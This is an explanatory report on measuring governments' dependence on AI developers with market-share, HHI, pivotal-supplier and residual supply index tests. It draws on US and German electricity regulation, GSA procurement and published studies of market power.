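# Pivotal-supplier and residual-supply tests of AI companies' leverage over governments

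## Why is market share a poor guide to a government's dependence on an AI company?

A pivotal-supplier test shows whether the buyers in a market could manage without one of its sellers. Electricity regulators subtract one company's power stations from the total and check whether the remaining stations could meet demand. If they could not, the company is pivotal. A related measure, the residual supply index, shows how close a company is to being pivotal.

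The same question arises when governments buy artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies train the most capable models and set conditions on their use, so a company may refuse a use that a government wants. How much a refusal matters depends on whether the government can get the work done with another model. Market share, meaning one seller's percentage of all sales or capacity in a market, is the obvious first measure of this dependence, but a company's power to deny a government anything can be much smaller or greater than its share suggests. Three American companies took 88% of business spending on language models in 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show whether a government could replace any one of them.

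### What developers sell to governments

A language model is a program that produces text and code in response to instructions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, sell access in several forms. Office staff can use a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Programmers can use a coding agent, which writes and changes software over many steps. An agency can also connect its own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each token, a small unit of text.

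Much of the work is clerical or technical. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that about 500 US federal, state and local organisations were using Claude, including for backlogs, records, forms and old software. Utah gave the company's coding agent to 34 developers in ten state agencies, and 71% reported saving 20 hours or more over a four-week pilot. A federal security team used another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, to find and repair a flaw that human testers had missed the month before and that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own successes, and they don't show whether a rival's model would have done as well.

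An agency can buy AI models from the developer or a reseller, often on terms already negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing arm. In November 2026, GSA's purchasing page *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence") listed products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI.

Cloud companies also sell AI models, so agencies that build their own tools can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. This route matters because a model needs official authorisation to run on a given government network. Federal agencies usually authorise cloud services through FedRAMP, a security review shared across agencies. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had used Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds to reach agencies while awaiting their own accreditation. Authorisation also depends on how sensitive the work is. By October 2026,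 Claude had FedRAMP High authorisation on both Amazon's and Google's clouds, but only some Claude models were authorised for the military's more sensitive unclassified work, and only on Amazon's government cloud. Classified networks require separate authorisation.

Contractors also build models into their own products. An agency that buys such a product may depend on a developer with which it has no contract, and the contractor may have little control over the model either. In 2026, Palantir, which sells data-analysis platforms to governments, objected to a purchasing rule proposed by GSA, arguing that it would hold platform companies responsible for models they do not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

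An agency can get Claude from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, but these sellers all offer the same developer's model, so all three offers may disappear if Anthropic withdraws its consent.

### How a developer refuses a use

A developer can refuse a government some uses of a model without ending the relationship. Developers prohibit certain uses in advance through published usage policies, and they add further limits in individual contracts. They can enforce these limits by training the model to turn down such requests or by cutting off the customer.

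Military contracts have carried limits of this kind. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth $200 million, and according to *Agentic AI in Government Innovation*, the company committed to "strict usage policies" as part of the partnership. Such limits led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Governments also set their own terms. GSA included its AI conditions, which are meant to safeguard government data, in the agreement it announced with OpenAI in 2026.

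Anthropic has already cut off some commercial customers. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), it cut off the coding company Windsurf in April 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it, and OpenAI that August. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool. The motive was commercial rivalry, so these cases are weak evidence about when a developer would refuse a government. They do show that a developer can cut off access quickly, and the xAI case shows that buying through an intermediary doesn't guarantee access.

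Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's continuing consent. The developer may still attach a licence, but it cannot cut off access.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise the market shares of all sellers in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

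HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of sellers' market shares, which gives large sellers extra weight. Morris, Dutra and Cobb (2021), in *Alternative Measures of “Representative Market Prices” for FERC Delivered Price Tests*, give the example of four sellers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, which produces an HHI of 3,000. Four equal sellers would produce 2,500, and a monopoly would produce 10,000.

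For language models, a much-quoted set of shares comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed 495 people who make AI decisions at US companies. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published accounts where they could. They estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three shares give:

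40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% went to Meta's Llama models, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers. If one company had held all of it, that would have added 12², or 144, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares. The index therefore lies between 2,770 and 2,914, so the market is about as concentrated as one divided equally among three or four sellers.

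US competition authorities would call that highly concentrated. The figure is above the 1,800 threshold in *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. It is also above the 2,500 threshold in the 2010 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The FTC confirmed in 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

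However, the threshold only helps the authorities decide which mergers to challenge. They presume that a merger harms competition if it would leave the HHI above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut this. No rule prohibits a high HHI in a market where no companies are merging.

The shares themselves are also less reliable than the arithmetic. Brookings applied them to the whole $37 billion that businesses spent on generative AI in 2025, but Tully and colleagues calculated them only for the $12.5 billion spent on API access to models. Langfuse (2025), a company that sells tools for building applications on language models, counted different customers and put OpenAI at 55.3% in September 2025, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at only 7.3%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 3,283. Both sets of figures describe a highly concentrated market,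 but with different leaders.

Neither set measures government purchases, and shares of government spending could be badly misleading. In November 2026, GSA's price for Google's Gemini for Government was $0.47 per agency, while Anthropic and OpenAI offered agencies a discount on each token. An agency could therefore use Gemini in every office and add only $0.47 to Google's measured sales.

### What the index leaves out

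The main problem with market shares, which better data would not fix, is that they add up to 100% whether sellers have barely enough capacity or twice as much as buyers need. In each of three hypothetical markets, four sellers have 40%, 27%, 21% and 12% of both sales and capacity. Buyers in each market need 100 units, and the largest seller withdraws.

| | Market A | Market B | Market C |
|---|---|---|---|
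| HHI | 2,914 | 2,914 | 2,914 |
| Total capacity before the withdrawal | 100 | 200 | 200, half of it usable only after six months' notice |
| Capacity of the other three sellers | 60 | 120 | 60 at first, 120 after six months |
| Shortfall | 40 | None | 40 for six months |

Buyers in Market A cannot do without the largest seller. In Market B they can replace it at once, and in Market C they can replace it only if they can wait. The HHI is the same in all three because it doesn't measure how much buyers need, whether other sellers could supply it, or how soon.

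Electricity regulators have to deal with the first of these gaps even when they use the HHI. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which reviews mergers of US power companies, has applicants calculate shares from the generating capacity each seller could deliver instead of from past sales. Because supply and demand change through the year, applicants typically repeat the calculation for ten combinations of season and demand. The results can still be sensitive to the assumed electricity price. For one market, Morris and colleagues calculated the HHI using only the capacity that sellers had not already committed to customers. Raising the assumed price by 10% changed the HHI by 137 points on average and by as much as 453.

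Market share measures how many customers a seller has now, not whether other sellers could do the same job. Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share of the market for models used in coding at 54%, against 21% for OpenAI. But Brookings argued in March 2026 that the latest OpenAI and Google models had made similar advances in coding, so a software company that lost Claude could move to one of them. Far more customers may choose the best product even when the second-best would be good enough. Conversely, a company with 5% of all sales could be the only one authorised on the network where an agency does its most sensitive work.

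Market share can understate how much open-weight models could supply. They had 11% of the business market in 2025, but a government with enough computers could expand its own use of one without asking the developer for more. Rules can remove that option without changing any company's market share. GSA's proposed purchasing rule would pass obligations down to model publishers, and Nvidia told the agency that open publishers could not meet them and would drop out of government contracting. Nvidia has an interest in the success of open models because many of them run on its chips, but Will found that Palantir and Microsoft had also raised concerns about how the rule treated open models.

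Similar products make an AI company easier to replace, but they also carry a risk. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warned of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers sell nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. A government could then replace a company that refused its request and still be exposed to the same flaws.

The time needed to switch suppliers is harder to judge from the published figures. Businesses have changed models quickly. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, found that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025. The HHI barely reflects this change. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had shares of 50%, 12% and 7%, which contributed 2,693 points to the index, close to the 2,770 that the same three companies contributed two years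 later, when Anthropic led.

That record is encouraging for a buyer with a year or two, but an agency may have much less time. It has to find a replacement with the right authorisation, get a contract, and then test the new model in its own systems. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) noted that agencies ordinarily spend months negotiating terms for a model unless GSA has already set them. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies were missing chances to learn from earlier AI purchases, including which contract terms had worked. An agency in a hurry may therefore have to work through questions that another agency has already settled.

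Even a ready replacement helps a government only if its developer is willing to supply it. Brookings pointed out that, with so few large sellers, customers could find that all of them enforce similar restrictions. For each task, a government therefore needs to know whether any one developer is indispensable, and how many suppliers would have to refuse together before the task could not be done.

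## How do electricity regulators test whether a seller is indispensable?

Electricity regulators test whether a seller is pivotal in particular hours, because buyers may easily do without a company on a mild, windy afternoon yet need it on a cold, still evening. American and German regulators both use such tests, but they look at different hours and attach different legal consequences to the result.

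### Why market shares mislead in electricity

Electricity is hard to store, so generators have to produce it almost exactly when customers use it. Demand hardly responds to price in the short run, partly because many households pay a fixed tariff rather than the hourly wholesale price. Supply cannot grow much either once every available station is running, because new stations take years to build. In a sudden shortage, electricity buyers may therefore be unable for a few hours to draw on stocks, postpone purchases or turn to a rival that expands its output, as buyers in most other markets can.

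A large seller can profit from such hours by producing less. In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive station that buyers need usually sets the price for everyone. Suppose a company can sell 1,000 megawatts (MW) at €80 per megawatt-hour, for €80,000 an hour. If it shuts down 200 MW and the price rises to €120, it receives €96,000 an hour for the remaining 800 MW and also saves fuel.

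How far the price rises depends on how other sellers and buyers react. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, took a formula for this from economic models of markets with few sellers. Sheffrin worked at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid. In simplified notation, the formula is:

P − C = Q / (s + d)

P is the price at which the company offers its electricity, C is its cost of producing one more megawatt-hour, and Q is the amount it sells. For each $1 rise in price, other sellers increase output by s and buyers reduce demand by d. If Q is 3,000 MW, s is 100 MW and d is 20 MW, the company's most profitable price is $25 above C. If the other sellers have no capacity left, s falls to zero and the mark-up rises to $150.

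Annual market shares don't show when a seller is indispensable. *Wettbewerbsverhältnisse im Bereich der Erzeugung elektrischer Energie 2020* (2020), a report by Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, shows how widely a producer's share can vary within a year. RWE, the country's largest producer, generated 26% of the electricity in the market in 2019, but its share in individual 15-minute periods between October 2019 and September 2020 ranged from about 15% to about 40%. The share of Vattenfall, a smaller producer, ranged from almost nothing to about 20%. The two companies reached their highest shares on different days.

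Even a producer's annual share depends on whether one counts capacity or output. LEAG, another large German producer, had 8.6% of generating capacity in 2019 but produced 16.2% of the electricity.

### The pivotal test and the residual supply index

The pivotal test gives a yes-or-no answer for a given hour. Let S be total supply, D demand and U the seller's uncommitted supply, meaning the capacity that it has not already sold under long-term contract. The seller is pivotal if:

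S − U < D

This condition is equivalent to U > S − D, so a seller is pivotal when its uncommitted supply exceeds the market's surplus supply.

A yes-or-no answer leaves out how close the result was. Other sellers might have just enough capacity to meet demand or twice as much as they need, and the test would class the seller as not pivotal in both cases. Sheffrin objected that a company can have power over prices when it is nearly pivotal. The residual supply index (RSI) keeps the missing information by dividing residual supply by demand:

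RSI = (S − U) / D

An RSI of 0.96 means the rest of the market could meet 96% of demand, so the seller is pivotal. At 1.2, the rest of the market could meet all demand with 20% to spare. Regulators also write these figures as 96% and 120%.

If a seller has no long-term contracts, its uncommitted supply is simply its share of capacity multiplied by total supply. The formula then becomes:

RSI = (S / D) × (1 − share of capacity)

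A seller's share therefore matters, but so does the ratio of total supply to demand. The three hypothetical markets above all had the same Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), but the largest seller's RSI is 0.6 in Market A and 1.2 in Market B. In Market C, it rises from 0.6 to 1.2 after six months.

Capacity under long-term contract does not count against a seller because the seller has little to gain by withholding it. The contract fixes the price, so the seller earns no more for that electricity during a shortage. If the seller shut the station down, it might also have to buy replacement power at the higher market price to fulfill the contract. The regulator includes this capacity in total supply because it still serves customers, and doesn't subtract it when testing whether supply would be enough without the seller.

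This adjustment can change how a regulator sees a large company. A utility with many power stations may owe its own customers more electricity than it can generate. It then has to buy the difference, so high prices hurt it. A smaller company with no such obligations may have more reason to withhold supply.

### California's peak hour in 2001

Sheffrin worked out the RSI for the hour of highest demand in California in 2001. Demand was 45,197 MW and total supply was 47,155 MW. The largest seller had 3,683 MW, none of it under contract. This gives:

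RSI = (47,155 − 3,683) / 45,197 = 43,472 / 45,197 ≈ 0.96

Without that seller, California would have been 1,725 MW short, even though the seller had less than 8% of total supply. In a market where no seller has more than 8%, the HHI cannot exceed 800, which is less than half the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The largest seller was pivotal because the market had only 1,958 MW to spare. Any other company with more uncommitted supply than that (about 4% of the total) would also have been pivotal. If the largest seller had already committed 2,000 MW to customers under contract, it would not have been pivotal, because the regulator would have subtracted only its remaining 1,683 MW and the RSI would have been just above 1.

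Because the margin was so small, the supply figures matter. Sheffrin deducted outages from the capacity of fuel-burning stations. For sources such as hydroelectric and nuclear plants, she used the larger of the amount offered and the amount produced. She then added imports. These three components add up to only 43,169 MW, and Sheffrin explained the difference from the 47,155 MW total as an adjustment for losses. At the lower figure, supply would have fallen short of demand even with every seller taking part.

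One limit of the test is that in an outright shortage every seller is pivotal, however small, because the market cannot meet demand even if no one withholds supply. In California's peak hour of 2000, for example, demand was 50,421 MW and total supply was 47,443 MW. In 2002 supply exceeded demand again, but the largest seller, with about 9% of supply, still had an RSI of 0.94.

A calculation for a whole state can also miss local dependence. Sheffrin acknowledged that the RSI did not explicitly account for congestion, which occurs when power lines cannot carry all the electricity that buyers want to move. A city behind a congested line may need a nearby power station even when the state has plenty of capacity.

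### The US regulator's two screens

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) uses a pivotal test when it decides whether a company may sell wholesale electricity at market prices. The commission first looks for signs that the company has power over prices, because a company with that power could abuse the permission.

Under an early version of the test, the Supply Margin Assessment, a company failed if it was pivotal at the annual peak. Sheffrin considered this too strict, because a single hour could disqualify a company. The assessment was also criticized as too lenient, because it left out the reserves that a grid operator has to keep available and so could overstate spare supply. It also ignored possible collusion between sellers and didn't distinguish companies that gain from high prices from those that have to buy more than they sell.

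The commission later replaced the assessment with two screens. It codified them in Order No. 697 in 2007, as FERC's *Refinements to Horizontal Market Power Analysis for Sellers* (2019) recounts. Both use uncommitted capacity:

| | Market-share screen | Pivotal-supplier screen |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The company's share of all uncommitted capacity in the market | Whether the market could meet demand without the company and its affiliates |
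| Period | Each of the four seasons | The annual peak |
| Threshold | 20% | The company is pivotal |

A company can pass one screen and fail the other. If it has 30% of uncommitted capacity in a market with plenty to spare, it fails the market-share screen without being pivotal. A company with 10% may pass the market-share screen but still be pivotal if capacity is tight at the annual peak. FERC uses both screens to cover peak and off-peak periods, and to look for market power that a company could use alone or in coordination with others.

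The commission presumes that a company has market power if it fails either screen, and that it doesn't if it passes both. New evidence can rebut either presumption. The screens therefore help the commission decide, with little effort, which companies need a closer look.

A company that fails can present a delivered price test, a more detailed model of which stations could compete. As in a merger review, the company estimates a market price for each of ten combinations of season and demand. It then identifies the generators that could deliver electricity for no more than 5% above that price, given their costs and the space available on power lines. Capacity that is too expensive or cannot reach the buyers therefore no longer counts in its favor. After deducting the capacity that sellers need for their own customers, the company reports both market concentration and whether it is pivotal on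 this narrower measure of supply.

The two screens meet some of the objections to the Supply Margin Assessment, because they take contracts into account and a company can challenge a bad result. But the pivotal-supplier screen is still based on the annual peak, so a company that is pivotal only then gets the same result as one that is pivotal on hundreds of ordinary evenings. The data are historical, and most larger sellers update their analysis only every three years, although FERC can ask for a new one at any time.

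Failing a screen has also had little effect in the parts of the country where regional grid operators run organised electricity markets, which have their own monitoring and limits on sellers' conduct. FERC had routinely let companies in those markets keep their permission after failing, because it considered these safeguards sufficient. In 2019 it proposed to stop requiring the screens from many of these companies, because preparing them brought "little practical benefit".

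### Counting hours across a year

Sheffrin proposed calculating the RSI for every hour of the year instead of only the peak. A company would pass if its RSI was above 110% in at least 95% of hours, so it could fall short in about 438 hours a year. Sheffrin offered these numbers as a starting point for discussion and allowed for changing the threshold with experience.

The extra 10% was a precaution against collusion. If a company's RSI is exactly 100%, the other sellers can only just meet demand without it, so if it withheld its supply, any of them could cause a shortage by withholding too. At 110%, a second company could withhold an amount equal to 10% of demand before the market ran short. Regulators can also test groups of sellers directly.

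The 5% allowance, by contrast, existed because prices have to rise in some hours to show that electricity is scarce. Higher prices give customers a reason to save electricity and investors a reason to build new power stations. A regulator that tried to prevent all such price rises could discourage the investment that would make sellers easier to replace.

Sheffrin applied the rule to five unnamed suppliers in California in 2000, then repeated the calculation with an additional 5,050 MW of capacity, equal to about 10% of that year's peak demand:

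| Supplier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with an RSI below 110% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 21.9% | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| The same, with the additional capacity | 4.3% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Result with the additional capacity | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All five suppliers failed the test on the original figures. The additional capacity cut each supplier's critical hours by about three quarters, which left all five close to the cut-off. Suppliers 2 and 3 differed by only about 50 hours a year, yet one passed and the other failed. A regulator would have good reason to treat such companies alike despite their different results.

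### Germany's 5% rule

The Bundeskartellamt has used the RSI since its electricity market inquiry, completed in 2011. It calculates the index for each large producer in every 15-minute period. If a producer's RSI is below 1 for at least 5% of a year, or 438 hours, the office presumes that the producer dominates the market. The year can begin in any month.

The German rule has the same 5% allowance as the Californian proposal but is more lenient towards producers. It counts an hour against a producer only if the producer is pivotal in that hour, while the Californian proposal would count an hour even if the other suppliers could have met demand with 9% to spare.

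The office looks at a whole year because a producer might be pivotal in one quarter-hour by chance, for instance when a competitor's power station breaks down. But cold evenings and windless days occur about as often every year, so a company that is often indispensable at those times has lasting market power.

The Bundeskartellamt took the 5% figure from academic debate and noted that other competition authorities used it too. It acknowledged that a small difference in the data could change the result for a company close to the threshold. In the 2011 inquiry the exact figure made no difference, since the two largest producers exceeded it by roughly 500% to 1,000%.

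The office must decide what counts as supply and demand. It leaves out stations that are under maintenance or cannot start in time, and capacity that grid operators have reserved for emergencies. It also leaves out subsidised wind and solar power, but subtracts the demand that this power meets from total demand. Its simplified published formula has no term for long-term contracts.

Imports are especially hard to account for, because neighbouring countries may need their electricity at the same time as Germany. In its 2011 inquiry, the office counted the period's highest net imports as supply that was always available. It later judged that this gave too much weight to exceptional hours. From October 2019 to September 2020, net imports peaked at 13,591 MW but exceeded 12,000 MW in only three hours.

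The Bundeskartellamt therefore tried lower import figures. When it assumed that about 9,200 MW of imports were always available, it found RWE pivotal just under 1.6% of the time. Lowering the assumption to about 6,900 MW more than doubled that share, to just under 3.7%, which was still below 5%. The office also developed a method that varies the assumed imports with demand in neighbouring countries.

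RWE crossed the threshold the following year, and the positions of the three leading producers have changed repeatedly since then:

| Period | RWE | LEAG | EnBW |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 to September 2020 | Below 5% | Below 5% | Below 5% |
| October 2020 to September 2021 | Clearly above | Not clearly above | Not clearly above |
| October 2021 to March 2023 | Clearly above | Close to 5% | Close to 5% |
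| May 2023 to April 2024 | Above | Well below | Well below |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | Well above | Above | Close, but below |

These changes had much to do with events outside the companies' control. The Bundeskartellamt linked RWE's rise in 2020/21 to a recovery in demand, the first closures under Germany's coal phase-out and comparatively low renewable output. It found that the three leading producers' market power consolidated in the next period, even though Germany had brought several coal stations back into use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) attributed the relief in 2023/24 to weaker demand, more imports and those reactivated stations, and warned that it would not last.

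In the latest results, published on 19 February 2026, RWE and LEAG were each indispensable in more than 5% of hours, while EnBW fell just short of that threshold, according to Pasquini's *Growing clout of top suppliers poses risks to German power market* for Reuters. E&M powernews' *Cartel office warns of increasing concentration of power* (2026) placed RWE well above it. The reactivated coal stations had closed again, and other closures had reduced supply further. In about 23% of hours, Germany could meet its demand only with imports, according to Pappelbaum's *Marktmacht großer Stromerzeuger deutlich gestiegen* (2026).

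Market boundaries also affect these findings. Germany and Luxembourg form a single electricity trading zone, and some experts want to divide it so that prices reflect local conditions. The cartel office is critical of the idea. Pappelbaum explained that each large producer's power stations cluster in particular regions, so a producer could have a stronger position in a smaller zone than in the whole country.

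### What follows when a producer is pivotal

A producer doesn't break any law by exceeding the 5% threshold, and the reports are not formal findings of dominance. The Bundeskartellamt can make such a finding only in an individual case, after considering all the circumstances. But a dominant producer must not systematically withhold capacity that it could profitably use. The office publishes its results partly so that companies know when to expect this rule to apply to them.

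A producer also has to know when buyers cannot do without it. If it held back a power station in the wrong hour, competitors would replace the electricity and it would lose the sale. The Bundeskartellamt therefore examined whether RWE could predict its own pivotal periods and concluded that it could do so systematically. Cezanne, Wissler and colleagues (2026) state in *Marktmacht am Strommarkt*, a parliamentary question from the Left party, that producers can under certain conditions predict such periods with relative accuracy at least 24 hours in advance.

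High prices do not prove abuse. During spells of little wind and sun in November and December 2024, German wholesale prices rose above €300 per megawatt-hour for a time and peaked at more than €900. The average for the year was about €79, according to the country's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025). The cartel office examined how the five largest producers had used their power stations, and the two authorities found no evidence of abusive withholding. They attributed the high prices to a shortage of stations that could run on demand.

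Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, had reached a similar result in 2011. Its inquiry covered 2007 and 2008, when four companies made about 80% of first-time electricity sales and each was indispensable in many hours. It found that the leading producers had the means and the incentive to push up prices, but it found no evidence that they had systematically withheld substantial capacity.

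A study by Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, cited by Cezanne and colleagues, estimated that strategic behaviour earned electricity producers up to €20.5 billion extra during the energy crisis, between September 2021 and December 2022. The official inquiries looked at different years, so this estimate doesn't contradict them.

New power stations could make a leading producer easier to replace, but only if another company owns them. The cartel office's president, Andreas Mundt, recommended that no bidder receive more than 10% of the capacity in the government's tenders for new stations. Cezanne and colleagues pointed out that ten of the eleven awards in the first round, on 3 November 2026, went to RWE and LEAG. Under the RSI formula, a new station adds the same amount to total supply and to its owner's supply, so the owner's residual supply stays the same. If demand doesn't change,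 RWE's new stations can therefore make LEAG less indispensable, but not RWE itself.

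## How well does the residual supply index predict market power?

Economic theory suggests that prices will be high when the residual supply index (RSI) is low, and under strict assumptions it gives an exact formula. Studies of real markets have found that mark-ups tend to rise as the index falls, but the index explains only a small part of their hourly variation. One critic has blamed the apparent link on modelling errors. The index also depends on what an analyst counts as supply and demand. For 2018, California's grid operator and its market monitor differed about fivefold on how many hours were probably uncompetitive.

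### Newbery's formula

In *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets*, Newbery (2008) related the RSI to the Lerner index, a standard measure of a company's ability to raise prices. The Lerner index is the price minus the company's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), divided by the price. A company that sells electricity for €100 when its marginal cost is €80 has a Lerner index of 0.2.

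Suppose only one company can influence the price, because all the others are already running at full capacity. The company produces q MW, of which it has already sold x at a fixed contract price f. If the market price is p and total production cost is C, its hourly profit is:

Profit = p(q − x) + fx − C

If the company produces one more megawatt, buyers will take it only at a lower price. How far the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. With total demand Q, one more megawatt lowers the price by p/(εQ). The company loses that amount on each megawatt it sells at the market price, but loses nothing on its contracts. Its profit is highest when this loss equals the gain from selling one more megawatt at a marginal cost of c:

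p − c = (q − x) × p/(εQ)

The other companies' capacity is Q − q, since they produce everything that the company itself does not. The RSI adds the contracted amount x to this and divides by demand:

RSI = (Q − q + x) / Q = 1 − (q − x)/Q

So (q − x)/Q equals 1 − RSI. Putting this into the profit condition and dividing by p gives Newbery's result:

(p − c) / p = (1 − RSI) / ε

Sheffrin's pricing formula leads to the same place if competitors cannot increase their output and the company's sales exclude those under contract.

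With an RSI of 0.95 and an elasticity of 0.25, the mark-up is 0.05/0.25, or 20% of the price. For example, suppose demand is 1,000 MW at a price of €100, competitors produce 900 MW, and the company produces 100 MW, half of it under contract. Its RSI is (900 + 50)/1,000 = 0.95. If it raised the price by €1, it would earn €50 more per hour on the 50 MW it sells at the market price. But demand would fall by 2.5 MW, and with a marginal cost of €80 the company would lose €20 of profit on each of those megawatts, or €50 in all. The gain and loss cancel out, so €100 is the company's most profitable price.

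Real mark-ups are lower than older models predict, partly because long-term contracts reduce a seller's gain from high prices. Those models divide a company's whole market share by the elasticity of demand. Newbery noted that this could give mark-ups of 150% to 200% of the price in concentrated European markets, but a mark-up above 100% of the price is impossible unless the marginal cost is negative.

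### Where the formula stops working

The formula uses demand at the price the company ends up charging, so an analyst cannot predict a future price just by inserting the current RSI. In the example, if the elasticity stayed at 0.25, demand at a competitive price of €80 would be about 1,057 MW and the RSI about 0.90. The formula would then give a mark-up of about 41%, twice the true figure, because the calculation would leave out the fall in demand as the price rises.

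Newbery also assumed that no further imports could reach the market and that the company maximised its profit in each hour. The most restrictive assumption is that competitors run at full capacity. If the RSI shows that competitors could meet all demand without the company, some of their capacity must normally be idle. They could then respond to a price rise by producing more, so the formula no longer applies. Newbery pointed out that mark-ups can still be high when no company is pivotal.

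If several companies can all hold back output, each one's competitors may produce less than their capacity, and the RSI overstates what they actually supply. The formula stays manageable when there are n companies of equal size with equal costs. If each has spare capacity equal to a fraction δ of its output, the mark-up becomes:

(p − c) / p = (1 + δ(1 − 1/n) − RSI) / ε

When almost all capacity is in use, δ is close to zero and the simple formula approximately holds. But even a little spare capacity matters when the RSI is close to 1. With three companies, 6% spare capacity, an RSI of 0.95 and an elasticity of 0.25, the mark-up is 36%, compared with 20% under the simple formula.

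Unequal companies are harder to model because they differ in how much they hold back. Newbery still obtained a straight-line relationship, but only by measuring the RSI against the part of demand that the flexible companies serve. Mulder and Schoonbeek, in *Decomposing changes in competition in the Dutch electricity market*, explained that the line also differs between companies in this case, because it depends on their costs and capacities. Two companies in the same market can therefore have the same RSI but different mark-ups.

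### Tests on real prices

Sheffrin plotted the Lerner index against the RSI for peak hours in California in the summer of 2000, during the state's electricity crisis. She reported a "significant correlation" between mark-ups, the RSI and the amount of electricity in use, and said the index predicted market power with high accuracy. But she gave no estimate in her slides of how much mark-ups rose as the RSI fell. Bataille, Steinmetz and Thorwarth (2014) noted in *Screening Instruments for Monitoring Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets* that later researchers still treated this work as the reference test, even though Sheffrin never published it as a paper.

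A much larger test came from the European Commission's inquiry into energy markets. The Commission hired the consultancy London Economics to study six national markets from 2003 to 2005. *Modelling EU Electricity Market Competition Using the Residual Supply Index* (Swinand, Scully and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team used data from power companies to simulate the cheapest way of meeting demand in each hour. The team took the running cost of the last power station needed in the simulation as the marginal cost and compared it with the price on the national power exchange.

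For each large company, the team then fitted a straight line through the hourly results:

Lerner index = a − b × RSI

If Newbery's simple formula holds, a and b should both equal 1/ε. The estimates for one large company in each of four countries were:

| Country | a | b | Elasticity implied by b | Mark-up on the fitted line at an RSI of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.56 | 3.13 | 0.32 | 59% of price |
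| Netherlands | 45.2 | 43.9 | 0.02 | 350% of price |
| Spain | 4.04 | 3.53 | 0.28 | 69% of price |
| Great Britain | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 30% of price |

Newbery found the German results surprisingly good. He put the implied elasticity at about 0.26, somewhat below the figure in the table, and noted that correcting for similarities between successive hours raised the coefficients. His elasticity is close to an estimate of about 0.23 for household demand in Scandinavia after the 2002 drought. But the Scandinavian estimate covers months of high prices, and customers have far less chance to respond within an hour.

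The other countries fit less well. British customers would have to be about 65 times as responsive to price as Dutch customers, which is hard to believe. The Dutch line also predicts an impossible mark-up at an RSI of 0.95. The similarity between a and b in the Netherlands means little, because the estimates there are so imprecise that even a difference of 4 would not be statistically significant. In Great Britain, where the estimates are most precise, the team could reject the hypothesis that a and b are equal.

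The RSI also left most of the variation in mark-ups unexplained. In Germany it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the Lerner index. The relationship was still highly statistically significant because the three years of data covered more than 26,000 hours, enough to detect a very weak tendency. An analyst could therefore be confident that mark-ups were higher on average when the RSI was low, but could not use the RSI to predict the mark-up in a particular hour accurately.

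The Lerner index may be part of the problem, because it divides by price and so becomes extreme when the price is near zero. If electricity costs €20 to produce and sells for €2, the mark-up is −90% of cost but −900% of price. When Swinand and colleagues measured mark-ups as a percentage of cost, the RSI explained 11% to 15% of the variation in Germany, about 11% in the Netherlands, 20% in Great Britain and 35% in Spain.

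### Market power or scarcity?

A low RSI often coincides with scarcity, which raises prices even in a competitive market, so a simple comparison can make scarcity look like market power. Swinand and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, accounting for spare capacity, fuel costs, seasons and peak hours. In a later article, *Modeling EU Electricity Market Competition Using the Residual Supply Index* (2010), Swinand, Scully and colleagues concluded that the RSI still helped to explain mark-ups.

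The detailed results from 2008 were less consistent. In Germany, the RSI of the largest company had no statistically significant effect after these adjustments, and a higher RSI for the second-largest went with higher mark-ups, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In Spain, the effect was in the expected direction. If the second-largest company's RSI was 1, a fall of 0.1 in the largest company's RSI raised the predicted mark-up by about 4% of cost. The same calculation for the Netherlands gives an increase of only 0.1%.

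The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because the RSI and the measure of spare capacity both rise and fall with the ratio of total supply to demand. This leaves little independent variation for estimating the effect of each in a regression.

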